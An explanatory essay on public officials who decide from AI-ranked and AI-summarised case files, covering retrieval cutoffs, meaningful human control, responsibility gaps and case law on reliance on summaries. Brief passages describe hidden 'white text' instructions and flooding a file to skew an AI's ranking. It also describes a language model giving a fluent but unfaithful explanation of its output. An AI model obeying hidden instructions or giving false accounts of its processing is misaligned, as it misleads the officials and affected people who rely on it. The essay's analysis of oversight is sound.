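# Officials who cannot explain what AI ranked, excluded or summarised: formal responsibility and actual control

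## How AI ranks, excludes and summarises material before an official decides

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare the files on which officials decide cases. Software searches a file, ranks its documents by likely relevance and summarises them. An official, who may be a caseworker, regulator, minister or judge, then decides from the results. The decision is legally the official's, whatever software prepared the papers. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says that Britain's Home Office uses two text-generating tools in every asylum decision. Canadian visa officers have worked from Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that sets out extracts from applications. An official can carefully study everything on her screen and still not know what is missing from it, or why.

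### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. An official at a care regulator must decide whether to revoke a care home's licence. The main allegation is that on eleven nights in January the home had no registered nurse on duty and residents went without their medication. The file holds 10,000 documents: rotas, medication charts, inspectors' notes, emails, complaints from families, witness statements and many invoices. She doesn't have time to read them all, so the regulator uses an AI system that shows her 1,000 documents and a four-page summary. She reads the summary twice, opens forty of the documents it mentions, finds that the summary describes them accurately, and is inclined to revoke the licence.

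A nurse wrote to the authority by hand to say that she worked those nights and gave the medication herself, but the system left her letter among the 9,000 documents that the regulator never sees. Much of the allegation relies on a statement by a care assistant, who later emailed to withdraw it. Her email is among the other 1,000 documents, but the summary sets out her statement and omits the withdrawal.

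The 1,000 documents are the shown set and the other 9,000 are the excluded set. The letter and the email are both material evidence, meaning evidence that could properly affect the outcome. Neither has to be true to count as material. The nurse may be protecting her employer, and the care assistant may have given way to pressure from a manager. The regulator has to judge that, but she cannot do so for documents she does not know exist.

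The official has formal responsibility for the decision, which she signs and legally answers for. Substantive control means being able to understand, check and change what determines the decision, and she has this at most in part. She understands the four pages and can change the result by refusing to sign, but she cannot check the selection because nothing on her screen shows that there was a letter. Theories of control differ on how much of each ability an official needs.

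### The path of a document through the system

Some systems leave out a stage or run two in the opposite order, but the care-home system follows a common pattern. A scanner first turns paper into an image, then text-recognition software turns the image into searchable text. Such software generally reads clean print more accurately than handwriting, faint copies or stamps. In the nurse's letter, it turns "medication" into "rnedicotion" three times without giving a warning. Anyone who opens the image sees a legible letter, but every later stage works on the garbled text. A page scanned upside down may yield no text at all, in which case no text search will find it.

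Software can also process text that a person cannot see. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the senior judges of England and Wales warn of "white text", words in white on a white background that can carry keywords or hidden instructions. A party could move a dull invoice up the ranking by hiding the words of the allegation in it.

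Next the system removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, the software measures how much text two documents share and drops one if the overlap is above a set level, say 95 per cent. In the invented case, the care assistant withdrew her statement in a fresh email, which the system kept. Suppose she had instead replied to an email that contained her 900-word statement, adding twenty words of her own. The two documents would then have been about 98 per cent the same, and if the software kept the older one, it would have removed her withdrawal as a duplicate.

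The software then splits each document into passages of perhaps 300 words, because a short passage is easier to match to a question than a forty-page report. It cuts wherever the word count runs out, so one passage of the nurse's letter ends by naming the nights in question, and the next begins "I gave all of them their tablets at ten". The two passages contradict the allegation only when read together, because the first is just a list of dates and the second could be about any night.

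Scoring comes after that. Somebody has written a query, in this case "residents not given medication, no nurse on duty at night", and the system gives every passage a number for its likeness to the query. A document takes the score of its best passage. The care-home system does this with embeddings: a model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the list for the query, $q$, and the list for the passage, $p$:

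$$s(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The closer the score is to 1, the more similar the model rates the two texts. The nurse's letter scores 0.58. The score measures similarity to the query, which is only a proxy for relevance to the case. A query drafted from the allegation favours documents worded like the allegation. Good embeddings place "tablets" near "medication", so they miss less than a plain word search would, but garbled text such as "rnedicotion" harms both methods.

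Systems then exclude material that scores below a minimum or ranks below a fixed place. The care-home system keeps the 1,000 highest-ranked items, so it excludes the letter, which ranks 1,015th.

A second, slower model compares the query more closely with each document that passed the first cut, then reranks those documents. It cannot restore the letter, which has already been excluded. The new ranking determines which documents the regulator sees first and which fit into the next stage. The care assistant's email reads "I want to take back what I signed on 9 February". It mentions no nurse or medication, and it drops from 310th place to 640th.

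The language model that produces the summary can accept only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the documents average 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens, the 1,000 documents shown to the regulator come to two million tokens. If the model accepts only one million, the software fills the space from the top of the list and stops at about the 500th document. The model therefore produces its summary without the withdrawal email, which is number 640 in the regulator's own list. Some designs avoid this cutoff by summarising the documents in batches and then summarising the summaries, but details can be lost at either stage.

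The summary prompt, the standing instruction to the model, comes last. Here it asks for "the evidence for each allegation, in no more than four pages". Four pages hold about 2,000 words, an average of four words for each of the 500 documents, so the model has to leave out nearly everything. The prompt also asks only for evidence "for" each allegation, and a withdrawal is not evidence for one. A model that followed the instruction literally could therefore have left the withdrawal out even with the email in its input.

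People who had never heard of the nurse made choices at each of these stages. An engineer chose the 95 per cent and the 300 words, a purchasing team picked the text-recognition software, and a project manager asked for four pages because eight seemed too long. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dispute over whether the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it is accountable, and scholars ask whether existing mechanisms can still identify anyone who is.

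### A threshold or a fixed number of places

The cut usually takes one of two forms, and an official may not know which one her system uses. With a threshold $t$, the system shows a document when its score is at least $t$. With a fixed number of places $k$, it shows a document when fewer than $k$ others score higher.

Under a threshold, whether the letter is included depends on the letter, the query and the number $t$. Under fixed places, it also depends on the rest of the file. On Friday the care-home file held 9,960 documents, and the nurse's letter ranked 985th, inside the 1,000. On Monday the home's own solicitors sent in 40 more medication charts. Thirty of them scored above 0.58, and the letter fell to 1,015th, although its text, its score and the query had not changed. By cooperating, the home had pushed out the best evidence in its favour. A party who understood the mechanism could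 deliberately push out unfavourable evidence by sending in many documents that echo the query.

A threshold of 0.55 would have kept the letter in on both days. But a cosine of 0.55 may be strict for one query and lax for another, and every score shifts if the supplier swaps the embedding model. The regulator might get 60 documents in one case and 4,000 in the next, whereas a fixed number of places lets an authority plan reading time. Adding documents can also affect which ones pass the threshold, because some scoring methods weight a word by how rare it is in the file. New documents then alter the scores of old ones, though usually by much less than they alter the ranks.

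The difference also changes the true answer to "why did I not see this?" With a threshold of 0.60, the answer would simply be that the letter scored 0.58. With 1,000 places, the answer is that 1,014 other documents scored higher, and somebody has to look at a fair number of those documents too to judge whether that was reasonable.

### What can be read off each type of system

Whether anyone can give such an answer depends on what produced the score. Rystrøm and colleagues sort government systems by what they allow an official, a citizen or an auditor to do, and ignore engineering differences that don't change this. They distinguish rules that people write, rules that a machine learns but an expert can still inspect, learned rules that even experts cannot inspect, and general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They add agentic systems, which act over many steps with some autonomy.

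A hand-written rule is the easiest to check. If the system drops every document dated before 1 January, anyone with the rule and a document can tell whether the system dropped it. Rystrøm and colleagues give two cautions. Thousands of interacting rules can be more than any person can follow, and a clear rule can still have effects its author never considered. For example, a benefits rule that rejects anyone unemployed for more than six months also rejects women on maternity leave.

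Trained classifiers learn their rule from examples. Lawyers have used one kind, technology-assisted review, for years in disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties hand over documents. As the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary defines it, lawyers mark some documents as relevant by hand, and the system learns from their marks to pick out similar documents from a very large set. Classifiers vary greatly in how much an official can learn by inspecting them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and an auditor can look up the weights. A deep neural network has no such readable list, so an auditor can only vary the input and watch the output.

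TF-IDF, a word-weighting method that Rystrøm and colleagues also count as inspectable, produces scores that a person can check. Each occurrence of a query word in a document adds to its score the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. If "medication" occurs in 2,000 of the 10,000 documents, each occurrence adds $\ln(10{,}000/2{,}000) \approx 1.6$. A word that occurs in every document adds $\ln 1 = 0$. The nurse used "medication" three times and the text recognition garbled it each time, so her letter lost about 4.8 points. An analyst could find that out in a minute with a printout. The embeddings in the care-home system can't be checked this way, because they turn the letter into hundreds of numbers, none of which individually stands for anything a regulator could name.

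Embedding models and language models are both general-purpose, and are usually trained by an outside company on data that the authority cannot examine. The authority can read the prompt, the input and the output. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that it may also be tempted to rely on the supplier's general test results instead of testing the models on its own kind of case. New York City's MyCity chatbot ran on such models without enough testing on the subject it was meant to cover, and told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.

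Unlike the others, a language model lets an official type a question and get an answer in fluent English. The regulator might ask why the letter is not in the summary and be told that the letter had little bearing on the allegation. That reply is an explanation, because it states why the system produced its output, but it is false. The letter never reached the model, because a spoiled word and thirty medication charts had led to its exclusion two stages earlier. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, however convincing, reports what actually produced the output, and this reply has none. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such answers are not guaranteed to reflect the real basis of a decision, and that their persuasiveness may lead officials to check less.

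"Explainable" often means something looser in official documents. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts of England and Wales, lists it among nine principles for its use of AI. O'Reilly (2026) writes in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* that people will have access to information on how AI systems operate and be able to understand it, so that those affected can understand the outputs. A leaflet on embeddings and cut-offs might provide that information, but it would not tell the regulator or the nurse what happened to a particular letter.

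### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

Judges in the United Kingdom's immigration and asylum tribunals, who hear appeals against Home Office decisions, already prepare cases with a tool of this last type. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) issued guidance that introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat as a private tool on judges' own devices. The judiciary's *Cross-jurisdictional materials* lists that guidance among the documents for immigration and asylum judges. Its October 2025 replacement does not mention Copilot, and the law firm Hogan Lovells could not tell why the references had gone.

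The fullest account of what immigration judges do with Copilot is in a newspaper article, Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. It reports that the judges' training materials encourage them to generate case outlines, an index of the parties' evidence, and summaries of the bundle (the indexed set of papers for a hearing) with a timeline of events. Copilot can also list the issues in dispute and put them into a template for the decision. Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, demonstrated some of these uses in a training video and said that judges would arrive at hearings better prepared. HMCTS told the newspaper that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, a narrower description that does not fit very well with the training materials. The judiciary's published guidance only partly resolves this difference. It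 accepts summarising as a useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate, but gives no list of uses as specific as the newspaper's.

The sources agree more closely on what judges should not do. Eastern Eye reports an instruction not to use the tool for analysis, and HMCTS says that the AI plays no part in analysing or balancing evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October guidance lists legal research and legal analysis under "tasks not recommended", which is weaker than a ban. Its objection to research is that AI tools are a poor way to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, and its objection to analysis is that the public chatbots do not reason convincingly. It also bars judges from entering private or confidential information into a public chatbot. Its firmest sentence is about evidence: "Judges must always read the underlying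 documents."

A judge who follows that sentence will find the withdrawn statement even if the summary omits it. The tribunals' arrangement is therefore much safer than the regulator's, provided the judge can read the whole bundle before the hearing. No judge can do that with 10,000 documents, and the distinction between preparation and analysis is then little help. A list of disputed issues contains no explicit analysis, yet a judge who works down it will give less thought to any issue it leaves out. The care-home summary would also count as preparation under this distinction.

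Judges can have Copilot compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions, and comment on what the draft leaves out. If the summary omits the withdrawal, this comparison won't reveal that the draft ignores it. Judges can reliably catch such an omission only by checking the draft against the documents themselves.

In the tax case *Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall volunteered that he had used Copilot Chat, principally to summarise the documents. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, quotes him as treating the summaries only as a first draft, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that he satisfied himself of their accuracy. The October guidance says that judges do not generally need to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party to an immigration appeal may never learn that a summary existed.

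Most of these uses start from a bundle that the parties put together, which Copilot condenses without withholding anything from the judge. But courts are moving towards using AI to select material too. The legal directory Chambers says that judges hope to use Copilot to find things in files more efficiently. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Senior President of Tribunals’ Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions efforts to have AI fill in data fields from appeal papers that legal officers now read themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, told Scottish judges that AI would come into every aspect of their work. If a judge asks Copilot for every mention of an injury in a 600-page bundle, the passages it shows her will not include a handwritten medical note that the text recognition garbled, even though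 she has the whole bundle on her desk.

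## How to tell control from formal responsibility

The judge who has the whole bundle and the regulator who sees a tenth of her file both sign their decisions and answer for them in law. To tell which of them was in control, we need an idea of control that doesn't depend on the signature. Philosophers developed one for weapons that select their own targets. By the mid-2010s, many scholars and policy-makers agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and wrote that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions that use machine learning.

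They first argue that being "in the loop" does not by itself give a person control. Someone may be able to affect one part of a process but not a more important part. Or she may have too little information, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The care-home regulator can refuse to sign, but this does not affect the earlier step that disposed of the nurse's letter.

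Both conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. It holds that a person is responsible for an act if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism fails to respond to a reason when, for example, an agoraphobic man sees that somebody in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go, but cannot make himself leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "mechanism" to cover the machines through which people act. In the care-home case, it would include the scanner, the ranking, the summary and the regulator herself.

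### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a tennis match. Rain has interrupted the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final instead. A viewer who doesn't realise this watches Federer serve for the title, switches off, and concludes that Federer has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

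Software can be right in the same accidental way. An image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but somebody noticed that it was using the background to do so. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A short formula carries this over to the selection of evidence. Let $V(F)$ be everything the official sees of a file $F$, including the summary, and let $J$ be her judgement on what she sees. Her decision is then $D(F) = J(V(F))$. Now add to the file an item $m$ that ought to change the result. If the system leaves $m$ out and nothing else on her screen changes, then

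$$V(F \cup \{m\}) = V(F) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D(F \cup \{m\}) = D(F)$$

whatever $J$ is. She may be the most careful regulator in the country and it will make no difference. The nurse's letter, in 1,015th place, is an item of this kind: with or without it in the file, the regulator gets the same 1,000 documents and the same four pages.

A system can also respond to the wrong level of reason. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between reasons close to an action and the more distant reasons behind it. A system may track the close reasons perfectly without tracking the distant ones at all. The regulator's close reason is her query about missed medication, and the software matches documents to it competently. But her distant reason is to find out whether the allegation is true, and matching documents to the allegation's wording is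 a poor way to do that.

Writers disagree somewhat about whose reasons a system must respond to if it is to count as under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage, is in control of the attack and to blame for it. By the same reasoning, an official who knew that the software lost handwritten letters, and used it to get rid of them, would be in control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter view, on which a system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just to those that move its user. The stricter view suits public decisions better, because a regulator decides under a statute and her wish to close a home does not count as a reason for closing it. The two views are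 also closer than they look, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of legislators.

No selection responds to every material item. They accept this too, and say that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for their purpose.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

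The condition is demanding because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they will answer for it but overrate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, although together they know everything it requires. The same split could occur at the care regulator. An engineer at the supplier might know that the text recognition does poorly on handwriting but never have thought about a licence, while an official who works on licences all day assumes that the software can read a handwritten letter.

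*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds. A strict reading of that might rule out embeddings. The 2018 wording is easier to meet because it requires understanding capabilities and effects. A regulator who knows that the system ranks by likeness to a query, misreads handwriting and stops at 1,000 documents understands a good deal of what she needs without knowing the model's weights. *Epistemic Control* also notes that the original account leaves unclear whether control is all or nothing. For officials, it makes more sense to treat control as a matter of degree.

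Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say who should make the effort to gain this kind of understanding. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey and may sometimes override. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether his cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, responsibility for a later accident can trace back to that omission. But he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if they failed him, it may trace back to them instead. Designers have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult. A supplier that gives a regulator no way to see what its AI excluded has arguably breached that duty.

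### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that is supposed to prevent responsibility gaps. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines open such gaps. On his account, a person can be fairly held responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual meets this requirement by telling the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible for its normal operation, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.

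A machine that changes its own rules while it runs can leave no one with enough control to be justly blamed for what it does. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He imagines a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Adding a human supervisor often won't close the gap, because supervision is impossible when the machine uses more information than the supervisor has. Matthias observes that nobody would need a machine to diagnose lung cancer in places without a pathologist if an expert could check every diagnosis. Similarly, a regulator with time to read 10,000 documents would not need AI to rank them.

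Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can end up bearing moral and legal responsibility for a failure he had limited power to prevent. This protects the technology and the people behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps that were supplying more. They had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. A maintenance worker had also left a valve closed after a test two days before, and nothing in the control room displayed its position. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles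 Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

The operators' actions plainly made things worse, and Elish does not clear them. But she objects that they were blamed while the designers of the control room and the managers who had taken shortcuts in testing the valves largely escaped blame.

In a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral crumple zone, people blame the person nearest to the failure although she had little control over it. A gap can lead to a crumple zone, since a public that finds nobody to blame may settle for whoever was closest. A real gap calls for new rules on who bears the loss, or for not using the machine, while a crumple zone calls for looking for the people higher up who had more control.

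Suppose that a court overturns the care-home revocation when the nurse's letter comes to light, and the newspapers print the regulator's name. This looks much more like Elish's case than Matthias's. The system did not rewrite its own rules while in use, and the people who bought it and chose its settings could have tested it on handwritten letters. Those people exist, though finding them may be tedious. Saying that they didn't know doesn't help them much either. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) point out in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that a lack of understanding does not necessarily remove responsibility when an organisation had an obligation to obtain the knowledge.

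### Five questions

Tracking and tracing are hard to apply directly. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes them as high-level design requirements that still needed translating into properties a developer could look for. Someone judging an official has a narrower job than a developer, and five questions cover most of it.

1. Can the official find out what the system excluded? She needn't read it all. She does need to know that there is an excluded set and how big it is, and to be able to list it, search it and open things in it.
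2. Can she learn why, in terms that bear on the decision? "The letter scored 0.58" is true and of no use to her. "The software misread the handwriting" tells her that the low rank is no evidence about what the letter is worth. It also tells her where else to look, because software that misread one letter has probably misread others.
3. Can she reach the sources? For the nurse's letter this means the scanned image, since the extracted text is the very thing that went wrong. For a sentence in the summary it means the statement behind it, along with anything the witness sent in afterwards.
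4. Has she the time and authority to depart from the selection? A button marked "show all" is worth little to an official who must close a file a day, or who has to justify every extra hour to a manager.
5. Would a material item have changed the result? This is the tracking condition applied to the whole process, official included.

The answer to the last question can be "no" for an innocent reason. If six inspectors had watched the residents go without medication, one letter might rightly have made no difference. The question should therefore be asked about an item important enough that it should have changed the decision. If the decision would have stayed the same because that item could never have reached the official, or because she would never have looked, she did not control the decision.

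The first two questions are about whether she can understand the selection, the third is about whether she can check it, and the fourth is about whether she can change it. Zhu and colleagues give a similar list for accountability in general: understanding that fits the responsibility, access to the evidence, the authority to decide, and opportunities to respond. Neither list is a legal test, and the law sometimes requires less.

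### Two regulators and one order

Two hypothetical regulators, Doyle and Marsh, work in different offices of the same authority. Both have the care-home file, the same 1,000 documents and the same summary. Each finds the main allegation proved and signs an identically worded order revoking the licence.

Doyle's office bought the basic version of the system. She reads the summary twice, opens forty documents, and signs. Her screen doesn't show whether the system excluded any documents. When she asked at her training session whether the software could read handwriting, the trainer said it read everything.

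Marsh's office paid for a panel that lists the excluded documents and searches the scanned file, and a clerk there tags handwritten post as it arrives. The panel lists 120 handwritten items among the 9,000. Marsh needs ten hours to go through them at five minutes each, and her manager lets her postpone the decision by a week. She finds the nurse's letter, and the supplier explains how the software misread it. She then searches the file for the care assistant's name and finds the email in which the assistant withdrew her statement.

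Marsh follows up both documents. Timesheets from a hospital forty miles away show that the nurse was on its wards on all eleven nights. The care assistant tells Marsh that the home's manager dictated the withdrawal and stood over her while she typed it. Marsh concludes that the allegation is true and signs.

Doyle answers no to the first question and therefore to most of the others. Her order is correct, and she is in the same position as the viewer who switched off the tennis. If the timesheets had shown the nurse at the care home, Marsh would have refused to sign, but Doyle would still have signed the same order.

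Marsh passes, but by a limited margin. The panel let her deal thoroughly with the handwriting and with one witness, but it left 8,880 other documents. If she also read 200 of those, chosen at random, any particular document had about a 2 per cent chance of being in her sample, so she would probably have missed an important typed email that didn't name the care assistant. Whether her search was enough depends on the threshold set, and a decision that closes somebody's home justifies a high one.

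If Doyle had been given the panel, the clerk and the extra week but used none of them, she could answer yes to the first four questions but would have to answer no to the fifth. Blaming her would be fair, because she would have neglected the means of control she had. In the original version, most of the blame belongs elsewhere. Doyle made the kind of check the pilot is obliged to make, got a false answer, and had no way of discovering that it was false. If the order had been wrong, she would have been in the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

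### The case for institutional control

Some scholars would say that control belongs to the institution rather than the individual official, and that the institution exercises it when it decides whether and how to use the system. Officials never gathered large files alone. Before there was software to do it, clerks opened the post and juniors wrote the summaries, and officials trusted them. Tracing requires only that somebody in the chain understands the system, not necessarily the person who signs. An authority can also test a system on hundreds of files, while Marsh can examine only one.

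Much of the support for this view comes from how the alternative has worked in practice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes from the experiments that people mostly can't do what any of these policies requires of them. He thinks the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. Without that promise, a legislature or court might have asked whether the tool was fit for use at all.

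Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a secret commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, and responded by requiring judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by altering some of them, and there is no reason to have a score that may never alter a sentence.

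Human oversight also provides somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a facial recognition match, the police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the suppliers, who chose to put such a tool into use, were more responsible than the officers who used it. He would object even to perfect oversight, because it would make an unjust tool harder to oppose.

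Green would move the burden to the agency, in two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. The algorithm's role should be smaller the more the decision calls for individual discretion and the less the algorithm has been shown to work in rigorous tests. If staff will use the algorithm, experiments must first show that people decide better with it than without it, starting with lay people and then with practitioners. Second, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's case before the agency may use the tool. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a published report and an open meeting. This approach would do real good at the care regulator, where a trial with practising regulators might well have exposed a prompt that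 asks only for evidence "for" each allegation.

Tatiana Cutts reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Supervising Automated Decisions", her chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), *Money, Power, and AI*. She holds that safeguarding means gatekeeping, or deciding before a tool is used whether it takes the right considerations into account in the right way. Officials should not use a tool unless it makes fewer errors than unaided people and spreads them no less fairly, and if it does, they should resist the urge to correct it. In her view, they cannot make up for a bad tool by using discretion in individual cases. She cites a 1943 study in which a formula with two variables predicted the grades of 162 college students slightly better than counsellors who could draw on interviews and a battery of tests.

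Cutts argues that what the gatekeeper must examine depends on what the tool predicts. If it forecasts what a person will do, as COMPAS does, the gatekeeper needs to know which facts the forecast uses. The forecast should rest only on that person's own past actions, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn that those actions could count against them. For other predictions, such as whether two DNA samples match, statistical evidence of accuracy is enough and nobody has to inspect the software. A relevance score doesn't forecast anyone's conduct, so her scheme would seem to treat it like a DNA match. If so, Marsh would not need to second-guess a well-tested ranking.

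### What an institution's approval leaves open

Suppose the authority had done everything Green and Cutts ask. It tested the system on fifty old files, found that it showed officials 98 per cent of the relevant documents on average, held its public meeting and won approval. If the care-home file contains 300 relevant documents, that average would leave six unseen. Officials cannot tell from the approval which six are missing, or whether the system missed sixty in this file because so many of the home's witnesses write by hand. Matthias argues that even if 97 per cent of the lifts in his example run close to their best, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to answer who is responsible for the one that failed. The nurse and the owner of the home are likewise entitled to ask about their own file, and the approval is only evidence about files in general.

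Cutts writes that an individualised decision may use what is true of other people, so long as it doesn't ignore relevant information about the person it concerns. Approval alone can't meet that standard. A revocation that takes no account of the nurse's letter ignores relevant information about the person, however good the system's results on other files.

Her dilemma also applies more to scores than to selections. An official who overrides a risk score replaces the machine's forecast with her own, which may well be worse. Marsh overrides nothing when she opens the handwritten letters, because she keeps the 1,000 documents and adds to them. A ranking can be far better than any person at searching 10,000 documents and still fail on a class of papers that a person can read easily, in which case the two together do better than either alone. Green's doubts about oversight therefore apply less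 strongly here. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and most of his evidence concerns predictions and matches of that sort. Reading a letter and seeing that it contradicts the allegation is a different and easier task. The hard part is finding the letter, which Marsh could do only because her office had bought the panel.

The institutional view is right that the people who write contracts and set caseloads largely settle whether an official can answer yes to the first four questions before she opens the file. The review *Human-controllable AI* (2025) records continuing debate over how to divide responsibility between operators and designers. But the manager who chose the basic version for Doyle's office decided what Doyle would be able to know, and should answer for that choice. That doesn't mean the institution can do the official's part for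 her. Somebody still has to look for the letter in the file, and if the authority gives no one the means to do so, no one is in control of the decision.

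## When the law lets an official decide on material selected by others

Long before Doyle and Marsh had software, courts had to decide when an official may rely on material selected by others. In an early case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that livestock market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence, and knew of it only from talking to his staff. The Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not received the hearing that the statute required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the one who decides must hear, but he interpreted "hear" broadly. An examiner may take the evidence and subordinates may sift and analyse it, provided the Secretary himself considers the evidence that justifies his order.

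The rule proved hard to enforce. Before the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how he had studied the record. The justices said the questioning should never have happened, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes any more than a judge's.

*Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1966) concerned a board that divided farms among dairy companies. A committee of its members heard the witnesses and wrote a report that recommended new zones but did not set out what the witnesses had said. The board adopted the recommendation. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, set the decision aside because the board had not heard the farmers in any sense. It added that a board might act on a summary that was accurate and adequately disclosed the evidence and arguments.

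### Ministers and their departments

In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered a minister's decision based on an incomplete summary. A mining company stood to lose by a grant of Aboriginal land. During the official inquiry, it had been reluctant to reveal exactly where its uranium deposit lay, so the inquiry's report understated the loss. The company later wrote to earlier ministers to correct this. The department had the letters but did not mention them in its briefing to the new Minister, who approved the grant. The court said that a minister could not be expected to read all the papers himself and could reasonably rely on a summary. But if the summary omits a material, non-trivial fact that he is bound to consider, he has not considered it and his decision is invalid.

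Under the same judgment, a minister is bound to consider a matter only if the statute says so or if the statute's subject-matter, scope and purpose imply it. The English Court of Appeal applied this limit in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), a challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. The minister's briefing had left out an expert's opinion that the health stores relied on. The court upheld the ban because the minister was not legally bound to consider that opinion. It also rejected the government's argument that a minister knows whatever his officials know.

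The most recent of these cases is the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American with a partner and children in Australia, had lost his visa on character grounds and asked the Minister to restore it. The department gave the Minister a 13-page submission summarising what McQueen and his supporters had said, and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. It also attached 213 pages of original documents, including McQueen's handwritten request and a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community. The Minister read only the submission and the draft, and adopted the draft as his own reasons. *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* (Boughey, 2024) reports that the Minister decided within about thirty hours and sent the decision as a photograph of the signed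 page on somebody's lap in a car.

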